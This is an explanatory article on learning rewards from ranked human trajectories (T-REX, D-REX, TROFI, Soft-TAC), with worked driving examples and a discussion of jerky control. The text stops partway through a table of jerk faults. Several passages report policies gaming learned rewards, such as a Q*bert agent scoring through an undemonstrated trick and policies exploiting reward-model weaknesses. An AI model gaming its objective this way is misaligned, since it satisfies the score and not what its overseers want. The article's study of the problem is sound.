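# Learning rewards from ranked human trajectories, and why the resulting driving and robot policies can move jerkily

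## Rewards, policies and ranked demonstrations

Learning from ranked trajectories is a way to train a robot or a self-driving car when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People rank recorded attempts at a task from worst to best. A neural network then learns to score every moment of an attempt so that better attempts get higher totals, and a second round of training searches for behaviour with the highest total it can find. The approach is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. It has produced programs that outperform every attempt they learned from, but it can also produce a car that reaches its destination while jerking the steering wheel throughout the trip.

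### The vocabulary of one lane change

A car closing on a slow lorry on a motorway has to move one lane to the left. The lane change takes about six seconds, and the car's computer issues ten commands a second, so the lane change spans about 60 *time steps*. The *state* at each step is the information available to the computer: the car's position, speed and heading, and the gaps in the next lane. The *action* is the command it issues, here a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting. A *trajectory* is the whole recorded sequence of states, usually with the action taken in each, and a *segment* is a short piece of one. A two-second segment of this lane change contains 20 steps and may show the car crossing the line, but not why it changed lanes or how it settled afterwards.

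A *policy* is the rule that turns the current state into an action. Nowadays it is usually a neural network, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, allow it to output either a single action or a probability for each possible one. The *per-step reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$ is a number attached to one moment, and the *return* adds those numbers up over the trajectory:

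$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount*. At $\gamma = 1$ every moment counts equally. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward that arrives 60 steps from now, when the car has settled into its new lane, counts about 55% as much as the same reward now. At $\gamma = 0$ only the present step matters, so a car would never brake now to get a better gap later.

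Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is an average over everything the policy cannot control, such as whether the driver behind speeds up. The learner drives (nearly always in a simulator at first), collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher returns. Identifying those actions is much of the difficulty, because a late decision at step 20 may not lower the reward until the car brakes hard at step 50. The reward is the only description of the task in this objective, so the policy is not trained to protect anything the reward leaves out.

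### Why driving rewards are hard to write

A driving reward has to put progress, collisions, traffic law, comfort and wear on the vehicle onto one scale. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the reward functions in 19 publications, ten of them in detail, and finds flaws. Its simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The comparison could be calculated for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return.

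It is easy to write such a function by accident. Suppose a reward pays one point per metre of progress and deducts 100 for a collision. On a one-kilometre trip, the crash at the halfway mark earns 400 points and the parked car earns nothing. Raising the deduction to 2,000 puts those two in the right order, but now a completed trip earns 1,000 and a crash costs 1,500, so driving breaks even with staying parked when 40% of trips end in a crash. That is one collision every two kilometres. Knox and colleagues ran this break-even calculation on the nine published functions. None demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair.)

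One argument for lenient crash penalties is that, under a heavy penalty, a beginner's best option may be not to drive at all, and then it never learns. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start from a better policy, or raise the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value, so that the final reward still describes the task.

Other faults directly affect the lane change. One of the surveyed functions deducted points for changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Thirteen of the 19 publications contained similar hints that reward a style of driving instead of an outcome. A function that covers progress but omits the passenger's experience can produce driving with high acceleration and high *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, because neither affects the return.

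*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists poorly shaped rewards as a pervasive limitation. Adding more terms to the reward may not fix this. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that a standard learning algorithm failed to optimise a popular many-term driving reward once they enlarged the batches of data it learned from. A reward based mainly on the share of the route completed kept working at that scale and beat more elaborate rewards by a large margin on a CARLA benchmark. This supports simple hand-written rewards, at least for getting a car to its destination. But two lane changes that both complete the route can feel very different to a passenger.

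Most passengers could say which of two rides they preferred. Knox and colleagues observe that people struggle to give trajectories consistent numerical scores but often find it easy to judge which of two is better.

### Copying, justifying and explaining

The most direct use of human data is to copy it. In *behaviour cloning*, a person performs the task, a recorder stores the state and action at every step, and a network learns to predict the action from the state, without using a reward. The person has to drive well, because the network learns their mistakes along with their skill. If the cloned policy drifts half a metre further left than any human driver did, it also reaches states absent from the recordings, where its next error is likely to be larger. Gammelli and colleagues describe a method in which an expert goes back over the states the learner reached and supplies the right action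 for each. This helps with the drift, but the network is still trained only to match the expert.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to the reward behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A cloned policy might pick up "steer two degrees left at this point", whereas an inferred reward might capture a liking for long gaps, which still makes sense on a road the demonstrator never drove. The person again has to perform the task, and the method assumes that the performance was optimal or close to it. (A common softer version, Boltzmann rationality, assumes only that people choose better options with higher probability.)

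Even granting that assumption, behaviour does not pin down the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes any driving whatsoever optimal, and many less silly rewards fit the same drive equally well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who used driving as their example of a task whose reward is hard to write down, found a way to live with this. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to the next car:

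$$r(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$$

The expected return of a policy is then $w^\top \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the policy's average discounted total for each feature. If the learner's totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, the two returns differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every weight vector of length at most 1. So the learner performs about as well as the expert even if nobody finds the true weights.

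The same bound also means that a learner that matches the demonstrator's totals cannot do much better than the demonstrator. If the person merges late and brakes hard, the matching policy does too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the general flaw of the approach, which looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations. The paper mentions an exception, a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can outperform its demonstrator if it knows in advance which features help and which hurt.

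Brown and colleagues' own proposal, T-REX, looks for a reward that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher returns. For example, a ranking might cover three recorded lane changes. In the worst, the driver hesitates and gives up. In the middle one, the driver merges late and brakes hard. In the best, the driver merges in good time but wobbles on the way across. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, given only the best lane change, has to treat the wobble as part of what the driver wanted. In the ranking, however, earlier merging and gentler braking go with a higher place. If the fitted reward captures that trend, it can give an even higher return to a lane change that is earlier and gentler than all three, even though nobody has driven it. The zero reward is ruled out because it gives every drive the same return and so cannot rank one above another.

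Ranking requires much less of the person, because none of the drives has to be good and the person who ranks them need not be able to drive. Of these three kinds of data, only rankings also show which behavior is better, so only the ranking-based method is designed to exceed the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues trained policies that outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In the eighth, Hero, the policy scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. Extrapolation assumes that the trend in the rankings continues beyond the best demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a small one-step dataset to make extrapolation fail. Every reward that best fits the comparisons in that dataset rates the truly optimal action as clearly inferior.

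### Who made the drives

"Ranked demonstrations" covers two situations. In one, people produce the behaviour and someone ranks the results afterwards. Brown and colleagues trained agents on recordings of novice players of five Atari games, ordered by actual score, and the agents beat the best human recording in three of them. In the other, software produces the behaviour and people only judge it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a learning agent's own attempts and asked which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. About an hour of these judgments was enough to teach behaviours for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward, including a simulated robot's backflip and keeping pace with traffic in a racing game.

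Recent driving research tends to use machine-generated drives. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses preferences over 56 time trials by the preprogrammed opponents in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to learn a reward for fast driving. It learns rewards for aggressive and timid styles from drives by a trained agent. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published human ratings of driving on real roads. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues had expert raters score three candidate five-second trajectories from 0 to 10 at critical moments, in a dataset that includes forced lane changes. Waymo uses these scores to grade other people's driving models, but they are the same kind of judgment as the preferences used to learn rewards.

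Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, so asking them to judge machine-made drives can reveal preferences that recording their own driving would not. The source of the drives probably also matters for smoothness. People do not reverse a steering wheel ten times a second, so a set of human drives is unlikely to contain an example of that fault for anyone to rank last.

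### From a ranking to a policy

Whatever the source of the drives, learning from them takes two stages. The first fits a *reward model*, a network that takes in a single moment and outputs a reward for that step, so that the returns it assigns agree with the human ranking. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximise this learned reward instead of a hand-written one. In one baseline from *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), people compared side-by-side clips of simulated driving agents, the researchers fitted a reward model to the answers, and that model supplied rewards while a driving policy trained. Some systems alternate between the two stages. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as the policy improved, partly to stop it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

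Kaufmann and colleagues give practical reasons for learning the reward separately from the policy. Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, so the usual tools apply, and engineers can test the model before any car acts on it. The model can also score driving that nobody has ranked. *TROFI* (2025) applies this idea to a whole stored dataset by fitting a reward to a ranked subset of the trajectories, then using it to label every remaining state.

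The split also means that the policy trains on a reward for each tenth of a second, which no person supplied. A person only compared whole drives, or at least whole clips.

Reward learning and policy training can both succeed by their own measures and still produce a car that is unpleasant to ride in. *ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) describes driving policies that earn a high task reward while their speed commands jump between extremes and their steering oscillates rapidly. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) reports the same tendency in legged robots and animated characters, and *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) lists worn-out components and safety problems among the consequences. All three describe reinforcement learning in general, so rankings are not the origin of the problem,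 but there is little reason to expect a learned reward to prevent it. When Brown and colleagues trained their simulated robots, they added a standard hand-written penalty on joint torques to the learned reward. In the lane-change example, the reward model can reproduce a correct ranking and the policy can earn a higher return than any recorded drive, even while the steering command flips between left and right at every step of the lane change.

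## Fitting a reward network to a ranking

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) is a fairly short recipe, and several later methods reuse it with one step changed. As Brown and colleagues set it out in 2019, it goes like this:

1. Collect some trajectories and rank them from worst to best.
2. Pick two of them at random and cut a segment of the same length from each.
3. Run every state in both segments through one neural network, which outputs a reward for each state.
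4. Add up the rewards in each segment to get two returns.
5. Turn the difference between the returns into a probability that the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory is the better one, and adjust the network to raise that probability.
6. Repeat this thousands of times, then freeze the network and train a policy by reinforcement learning on the rewards it outputs.

The T-REX reward network takes only states as input, not actions, so it can be trained on recordings that lack steering commands. This also means that a sudden steering command can affect the reward only through the states that follow it.

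### From two returns to a loss

Step 5 contains most of the mathematics. Write $\hat r_\theta(s)$ for the network's output at state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and $\hat G(\tau)$ for the sum of those outputs over a segment. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$:

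$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\hat G(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat G(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat G(\tau_j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat G(\tau_j) - \hat G(\tau_i))}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. It is 0.5 when the returns are equal and rises towards 1 as the lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. They also point out that leaving the sum undiscounted amounts to assuming that the judge doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

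The *cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the loss for that pair is

$$L = -\log P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i)$$

and training lowers the sum of these losses over all the pairs.

In two of the earlier lane changes, one driver merges in good time and the other merges late and brakes hard. If an early version of the network gives the good merge a return of 2.0 and the late one 1.0, the lead is 1.0, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. After more training, the returns might be 3.0 and 0.5. The lead is then 2.5, the probability is 0.924 and the loss is 0.079. The order was already right, so the extra training only raised its probability.

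T-REX took this pairwise loss from Christiano and colleagues, who used it to train neural reward models in 2017. Their version also handles ties by counting each as half a vote for each trajectory, which pulls the two returns together. T-REX needs only one ranking, at the start, and a ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs. Brown and colleagues contrast this with a 2018 successor to the 2017 system, which used 3,400 comparisons per game. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the same formulas to judgments about which of two driving trajectories was more ethically appropriate.

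A comparison gives only the order of two drives, not the size of the gap between them or whether both were bad. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses human ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead. The method samples one trajectory from each rating class, ranks the sample by predicted return, and penalises the mean squared difference between each trajectory's predicted rank and its class. If the true classes are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67$. The ranking step uses a smoothed version of sorting because ordinary sorting has no useful gradient. In the paper's robot simulations, the method matched or beat earlier ones that learn from ratings or preferences. It still trains a per-step reward from a judgment on the whole trajectory.

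### Which way each state moves

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is simple enough to work out by hand. For the better segment it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat G(\tau_j)} = -(1 - P)$$

and for the worse segment it is the same number with a plus sign. Each state's reward enters the sum exactly once, so each state inherits the gradient of its whole segment. Training moves against the gradient. In the worked example, it pushes the reward of every state in the better lane change up with a strength of $1 - 0.731 = 0.269$, and the reward of every state in the worse one down with the same strength. Once the returns are 3.0 and 0.5, the push has fallen to 0.076. If the network had the returns the wrong way round, 1.0 for the better drive and 2.0 for the worse, the push would be 0.731. So training spends most of its effort on the pairs that the model currently gets wrong.

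The push is identical for every state in a segment. If the better driver wobbled while changing lanes, the wobbling states get the same upward push as the well-timed merge. The network can still learn to tell them apart because it uses the same parameters for every state, so the rewards of similar states move together. Suppose states with a comfortable gap behind the car appear 15 times in the better segment and 5 times in the worse one. The net push on their reward is $(15 - 5) \times 0.269$, or about 2.7 upwards. If wobbling states appear six times in each segment, their pushes roughly cancel. Over thousands of pairs, the model raises the reward of whatever is more common in better drives, whether or not the judge cared about it. A later section returns to this ambiguity.

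### The T-REX experiments

Sixty-six pairs are very few for training a neural network, so T-REX cuts its trajectories into segments. Two recordings of 1,000 steps contain hundreds of thousands of possible pairs of 50-step segments. However, T-REX labels each pair of segments using the ranking of the whole trajectories they came from. The driver who hesitated and gave up may have driven well for the first two seconds, but T-REX still labels those two seconds as worse than any segment of a better drive.

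For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by starting the segment from the better game no earlier than the segment from the worse one. This worked better than cutting segments at random. They suggest that it avoids comparing the end of a poor game with the beginning of a good one, and favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. In the racing game Enduro, a policy trained on a reward learned from short segments scored no points, so they compared whole games with most of the frames removed.

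The robot experiments used three simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Hopper, which has one leg; and Ant, which has four. Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from a partly trained agent and ranked them by their true score. They drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments and trained an ensemble of five networks, each on different pairs. They rescaled the five outputs to the same spread and averaged them. They then trained the policy to maximise that average plus the standard control penalty, which is covered in a later section.

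Given the nine worst HalfCheetah demonstrations, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5, T-REX trained a policy that covered 46.9. With better demonstrations, which reached 89.9, its policy covered 143.4, compared with 199.1 for a policy trained on the true reward. On Hopper, it used demonstrations that reached 3.7 to train a policy that covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 covered by a policy trained on the true reward. T-REX did much worse on Ant, where the demonstrations reached 54.6 but its policy covered only 7.3, and its learned reward correlated less well with the true one.

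The HalfCheetah's style of movement is perhaps more relevant here than the distance it covered. In the poorest demonstrations it crawled, and the policy trained on their ranking also crawled, only faster. A ranking of crawls that differ mostly in speed gives little evidence that running upright would be better, and even less about how smooth either movement should be.

In Atari, a policy could beat the best demonstration even when its learned reward was inaccurate. The Breakout policy scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, and its learned reward accurately predicted the true scores of games much better than those demonstrated. The Q\*bert policy scored 32,346, compared with 800, although its learned reward extrapolated poorly. It repeatedly collected points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which nobody had demonstrated. The Pong reward model gave its highest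 returns to long games without a clear winner. These scores come from the best of three training runs for each game, so the average scores would be lower.

### Rankings without a judge

Someone has to supply the ranking, and researchers have looked for ways to avoid this. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts are better, and got comparable results on most of the robot tasks.

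A more general method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), starts from unranked demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first clone the demonstrator's behaviour. They then run the clone at different noise levels, where a noise level of $\epsilon$ means that at each step it takes a completely random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its own action otherwise. They rank the resulting trajectories by noise level, treating less noise as better, and apply T-REX to that ranking. For the robots, they used 20 noise levels with five trajectories at each, which gave 100 ranked trajectories without human labels.

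Behavior that becomes rarer as the noise increases was probably part of what the demonstrator was trying to do, and any that stays equally common probably doesn't matter. Brown and colleagues also work out how quickly comparisons can narrow down a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a plane, so seven comparisons with randomly placed planes should remove about 99% of the candidates. In practice, nobody can sample random planes through the true reward, and noisy copies of one clone provide less varied comparisons.

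D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On HalfCheetah it scored 973, compared with 188 for the best demonstration, even though the cloned policy it started from scored below zero. On Hopper it averaged 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration, but the standard deviation between trials was 1,574. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost by 9.5 points on average and the best demonstration had won by 14.

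The method depends on behaviour getting worse as noise increases. Brown and colleagues checked this on two robots and seven Atari games and found a nearly steady decline. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex domains. In traffic, for example, a little noise could improve an overcautious cloned policy by moving it into the next lane when it would otherwise stay behind a lorry indefinitely. *Imitating the Imperfect* also criticises T-REX and D-REX for training the policy on a fixed learned reward, because the policy can reach states that appeared in none of the demonstrations, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* notes that its counterexample to ranking-based rewards, described earlier, also applies to D-REX, because D-REX changes the source of the ranking but keeps the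 same loss.

D-REX might have an accidental advantage for smooth motion, because it generates the jerky examples that human drives lack. A clone that takes random actions half the time steers very jerkily, and its drives all rank near the bottom. A reward model whose states include quantities like yaw rate could learn to score those drives low. This is a guess, because the D-REX experiments measured task scores and not smoothness.

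### Ranking part of a stored dataset

D-REX and T-REX both need a simulator in which the policy can practise. *TROFI*, from a team at the games company Electronic Arts and the University of Florence, does without one. Once a reward model fitted with the T-REX loss has labelled the stored dataset, an existing algorithm called TD3+BC trains a policy on the labelled data alone. The policy $\pi$ maximises

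$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2$$

where $Q(s, \pi(s))$ estimates the return that follows from the policy's action, $a$ is the action in the recording, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The squared term keeps the policy close to what somebody actually did. This matters because the policy can't try out a new action and discover that it was a mistake.

On most of the robot datasets, ranking 5% of the trajectories worked about as well as ranking them all. For one Hopper dataset, that meant ranking ten trajectories. On one HalfCheetah dataset, ranking 5% gave a score of 55.1, while ranking them all gave 43.2, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. The team has no explanation for this. It also chose the best proportion for each dataset in preliminary tests, so its main results are somewhat flattering. In these experiments, the team ranked trajectories by their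 true scores as a stand-in for human judgment.

*TROFI* scored a total of 1,017 across 12 robot datasets, slightly more than the same algorithm with the true reward (992) and far more than plain behaviour cloning (583). The team attributes its lead over the true reward to the learned reward being easier to optimise; the higher score does not mean the learned reward was more accurate. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the estimates of $Q$ had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual discounted returns under the learned reward, but only 0.14 under the true one. Performance also improved when the team rescaled the true reward to look more like the learned one. The data account for part of *TROFI*'s score too. On the expert Hopper dataset, a policy trained with a constant reward at every step still scored 95, against 111 for *TROFI*.

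On a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, *TROFI* scored a total of 128, against 707 for cloning. Training with the true reward gave only 124, so the problem was probably in the policy training, and a better ranking would not have fixed it.

### When the ranking is wrong

People make mistakes when they rank things, and using segments adds more errors. To test how much error T-REX tolerates, Brown and colleagues started from a correct ranking of nine Hopper demonstrations and repeatedly swapped neighbours. Performance stayed good until about 15% of the pairs, or about five of 36, were in the wrong order. Swapping neighbours is a fairly mild test, since it mostly confuses trajectories of similar quality. *TROFI* reports that when 20% of the trajectories in two rankings were moved to random positions, one score fell from 92.5 to 90.0 and the other from 34.5 to 33.8.

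Real human error rates were higher. Brown and colleagues showed pairs of Atari videos to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked which player did better. They collected six answers per pair, took the most common one, and threw out ties and pairs where most workers were unsure. Even so, the share of correct labels ranged from 59% in Enduro to 88% in Breakout. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

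Label accuracy did not predict which five. Beam Rider succeeded with 63% correct labels, scoring 3,457 against a best demonstration of 1,332, while Pong failed with 80%. With 59%, T-REX scored almost nothing on Enduro, although it had scored 587 with a correct ranking. So the 15% figure comes from one robot and shouldn't serve as a general safety margin. It probably matters more whether the errors are scattered, and so tend to cancel, or all lean the same way. If every judge mistakes fast driving for good driving, adding more judges won't correct the error.

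Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the Bradley-Terry probability $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better. With this change, each answer has a predicted probability of at least 5%, so the loss on a single pair is at most $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0.

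### Soft-TAC: a loss that saturates

Without an allowance of that kind, one wrong label can badly affect training. Cross-entropy pushes hardest on the pairs the model gets most wrong, and it treats a mislabelled pair as the model's error. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, by a team led from Sony AI, proposes a different loss for this reason.

The trajectory alignment coefficient, or TAC, measures how well a reward function agrees with a set of human preferences. Leaving ties aside, it is the number of pairs that the reward puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total. A score of 1 means full agreement and $-1$ means that every pair is backwards. Counting gives no gradient to train on, so *Soft-TAC* replaces the count with a smooth curve, the hyperbolic tangent. For a pair in which $\tau_j$ is the better trajectory, the loss is

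$$L = 1 - \tanh\big(\alpha\,(\hat G(\tau_j) - \hat G(\tau_i))\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the curve bends, and the Sony team used $\alpha = 1$. In the lane-change example, returns of 2.0 and 1.0 give a loss of 0.238, and returns of 3.0 and 0.5 give 0.013. The loss never exceeds 2, however badly the model misranks a pair. The table shows how large each loss's gradient is with respect to the two returns, depending on how far the better drive's return is ahead.

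| Lead of the better drive | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with the 10% allowance | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.5 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| +1 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.420 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 1.000 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.420 |
| −2.5 | 0.924 | 0.533 | 0.027 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.107 | 0.0002 |

Soft-TAC's gradient is largest on pairs that the model can't yet separate and fades to zero when the model confidently contradicts a label. Training then effectively ignores the label, which helps if the label is wrong but hurts if it is right and the model started out badly. With the older 10% allowance, the gradient also fades, but later and less completely. The Sony team compared Soft-TAC only with plain cross-entropy.

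A toy example from the same paper shows the mechanism. Five items have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the reward is a single weight $w$ times the value. Four comparisons correctly favour the higher of two neighbouring values, and a fifth wrongly favours 2 over 4. Under cross-entropy, the weight settles at about 0.5, where each correct comparison pushes it up with a strength of about 0.37 and the wrong one pushes it down with about 1.5, cancelling all four. Under Soft-TAC, the push from the wrong comparison drops to 0.0006 and the weight rises to 2.3. Both weights are positive, so both rewards put the five items in the correct order, and a policy that maximised either one alone would behave identically. The size of the weight matters only if the reward contains other terms.

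The paper also proves that label noise leaves the best reward unchanged, provided that each pair's label is wrong less than half the time. The reason is a symmetry. For any pair, the loss under one label plus the loss under the opposite label always comes to 2. If a label flips with probability $\eta$, the expected loss is therefore

$$(1-\eta)L + \eta(2 - L) = (1 - 2\eta)L + 2\eta$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, lowering this still lowers the true loss $L$. But the theorem assumes that some reward the model can represent fits all the correct preferences, and it holds in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, where the curve becomes a count again. The experiments used $\alpha = 1$, so the proof supports the idea but doesn't quite cover the loss the team trained with.

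*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) provides some independent evidence. It trained reward models to recognise the larger of two handwritten digits, with up to 40% of the labels flipped. With 30% or 40% flipped, models trained with either of two losses that have this symmetry were notably more accurate than models trained with the logistic loss, which is another name for the cross-entropy loss above. One of the two symmetric losses, the sigmoid loss, has the same shape as Soft-TAC but a different scale.

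The benefit is less clear with neural reward models and real human judges. The Sony team used ratings from six people for Hopper and seven for Reacher, a simulated arm, and converted the ratings into pairs. Soft-TAC averaged 1,011 on Hopper and $-23$ on Reacher, compared with 991 and $-31$ for cross-entropy. Neither difference was statistically significant. The true rewards reached 2,540 and $-3$, so most of the gap remained with either loss.

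### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

The clearest results come from the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, on the 13.6-kilometre Circuit de la Sarthe. The reward there was a weighted sum of features that engineers had already designed, not a neural network. The team learned one or two of the weights and kept the others fixed.

For fast driving, the team learned only the weight on progress along the track. They ranked the 56 time trials by lap time instead of human judgment, which gave 1,429 pairs. Training with plain cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, and training with Soft-TAC gave 7.0. The engineers' default was 1.0. The team then trained new policies on each reward using all 552 cars in the game, although the ranked laps covered only 19 of them.

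| Reward | Progress weight | Average lap time | Unfinished laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |
| Engineers' default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |

The team traced the low cross-entropy weight to the effect in the toy example, where a minority of misordered pairs cancelled out the rest. Measured lap times don't produce mislabeled pairs, so these were presumably pairs that a reward with one adjustable weight could not fit. Seven seconds a lap is a large gap in racing, but an engineer who set the weight to 7.0 by hand would have had exactly the same reward. The experiment therefore mainly shows that Soft-TAC found a good value for one weight.

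The aggressive and timid styles did involve human judgment. Experts watched videos of 79 races, grouped by car, and ranked each group from most aggressive to most timid without seeing any statistics. From the resulting 118 pairs, the team learned an overtaking weight and a collision penalty, both starting at a default of 0.5. For the aggressive style, both losses removed nearly all of the collision penalty, while Soft-TAC raised the overtaking weight to 2.7 and cross-entropy raised it to 1.4. For the timid style, both losses set the overtaking weight to zero, while Soft-TAC raised the collision penalty to 2.4 and cross-entropy raised it to 0.8.

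The policies differed as the weights would suggest. Aggressive Soft-TAC drivers left the track more often than those trained with cross-entropy or the default reward, and they collided more than the default drivers. They did not overtake significantly more than the default drivers or finish in better positions, probably because they lost the time they gained when they spun or ran onto the grass. Timid Soft-TAC drivers collided less, overtook less and finished further back than the default drivers. For every reward it compared, the team had selected the policies that showed each style most strongly, such as those with the most collisions for the aggressive style.

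Neither learned weight directly concerns how smoothly the car steers. If the experts had disliked jerky steering, that could have affected the fitted reward only through the weights on overtaking and collisions.

Even close agreement with a ranking doesn't guarantee a good policy. The same paper reports a study in which 11 reinforcement learning practitioners hand-tuned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The three whose rewards agreed least with an expert's preferences, with TAC scores between 0.24 and 0.42, all trained policies that never landed on the pad. Above that range, a higher score didn't always mean better landings. Policies trained on a reward with a TAC of 0.73 landed on the pad 17% of the time, while those trained on a reward with a TAC of 0.62 landed there every time.

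## What counts as unsmooth motion and how it is measured

Engineers usually judge the smoothness of a ride from jerk, which they calculate from the recorded motion. Lap times and game scores do not measure smoothness. However, people use the word "jerky" for several faults, some of which barely affect the calculated jerk.

### From position to jerk

Velocity, acceleration and jerk are the first, second and third rates of change of position. A recording contains samples instead of a continuous curve, so each quantity is the difference between two neighbouring samples divided by the time $\Delta t$ between them:

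$$v_t = \frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad \dot v_t = \frac{v_t - v_{t-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad j_t = \frac{\dot v_t - \dot v_{t-1}}{\Delta t}$$

Suppose a car's speed, sampled every 0.1 seconds, is 20.0, 20.2 and then 20.0 m/s. Its acceleration goes from +2 to −2 m/s², a change of 4 m/s² in 0.1 seconds. The jerk therefore has a magnitude of 40 m/s³, even though the speed varied by only 0.2 m/s.

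Steering produces jerk too. A car's sideways acceleration is its speed multiplied by its *yaw rate*, which is how fast its heading turns. At 30 m/s, a yaw rate that flips from about one degree per second left to one degree per second right changes the sideways acceleration from roughly 0.5 to −0.5 m/s². If the flip takes one time step of 0.1 s, the jerk is about 10 m/s³. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) calculate both kinds of jerk this way, using the simulated car's actual motion rather than the commands it received.

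Repeated differencing also magnifies measurement errors. At ten samples a second, an error of 1 cm/s in the middle speed reading changes the jerk by 2 m/s³, and an error of 1 cm in a single position can change it by 30 m/s³. Researchers therefore tend to smooth their data first, which can remove real jerks along with the noise. One study of everyday driving reported a 99th percentile of jerk of only 2.6 m/s³, but it had first averaged the acceleration over one second. Jerk figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time step and filter used.

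Calculating jerk with the formula requires at least three successive speeds. The state in the lane-change example contains only one, so a reward model given only that state cannot calculate jerk unless the state also includes recent accelerations or commands.

### Four faults that people call jerky

| Fault | In a car | In a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| One abrupt change | The car switches once from accelerating to hard braking | The arm stops dead above a cup instead of slowing down |
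| Action oscillation | The steering command flips left and right throughout a lane change | A joint motor buzzes back and forth while the gripper should be still |
| Jump between plans | One plan merges behind a van, the next merges ahead of it, and the car lurches at the switch | A new batch of planned movements starts from a slightly different joint angle |
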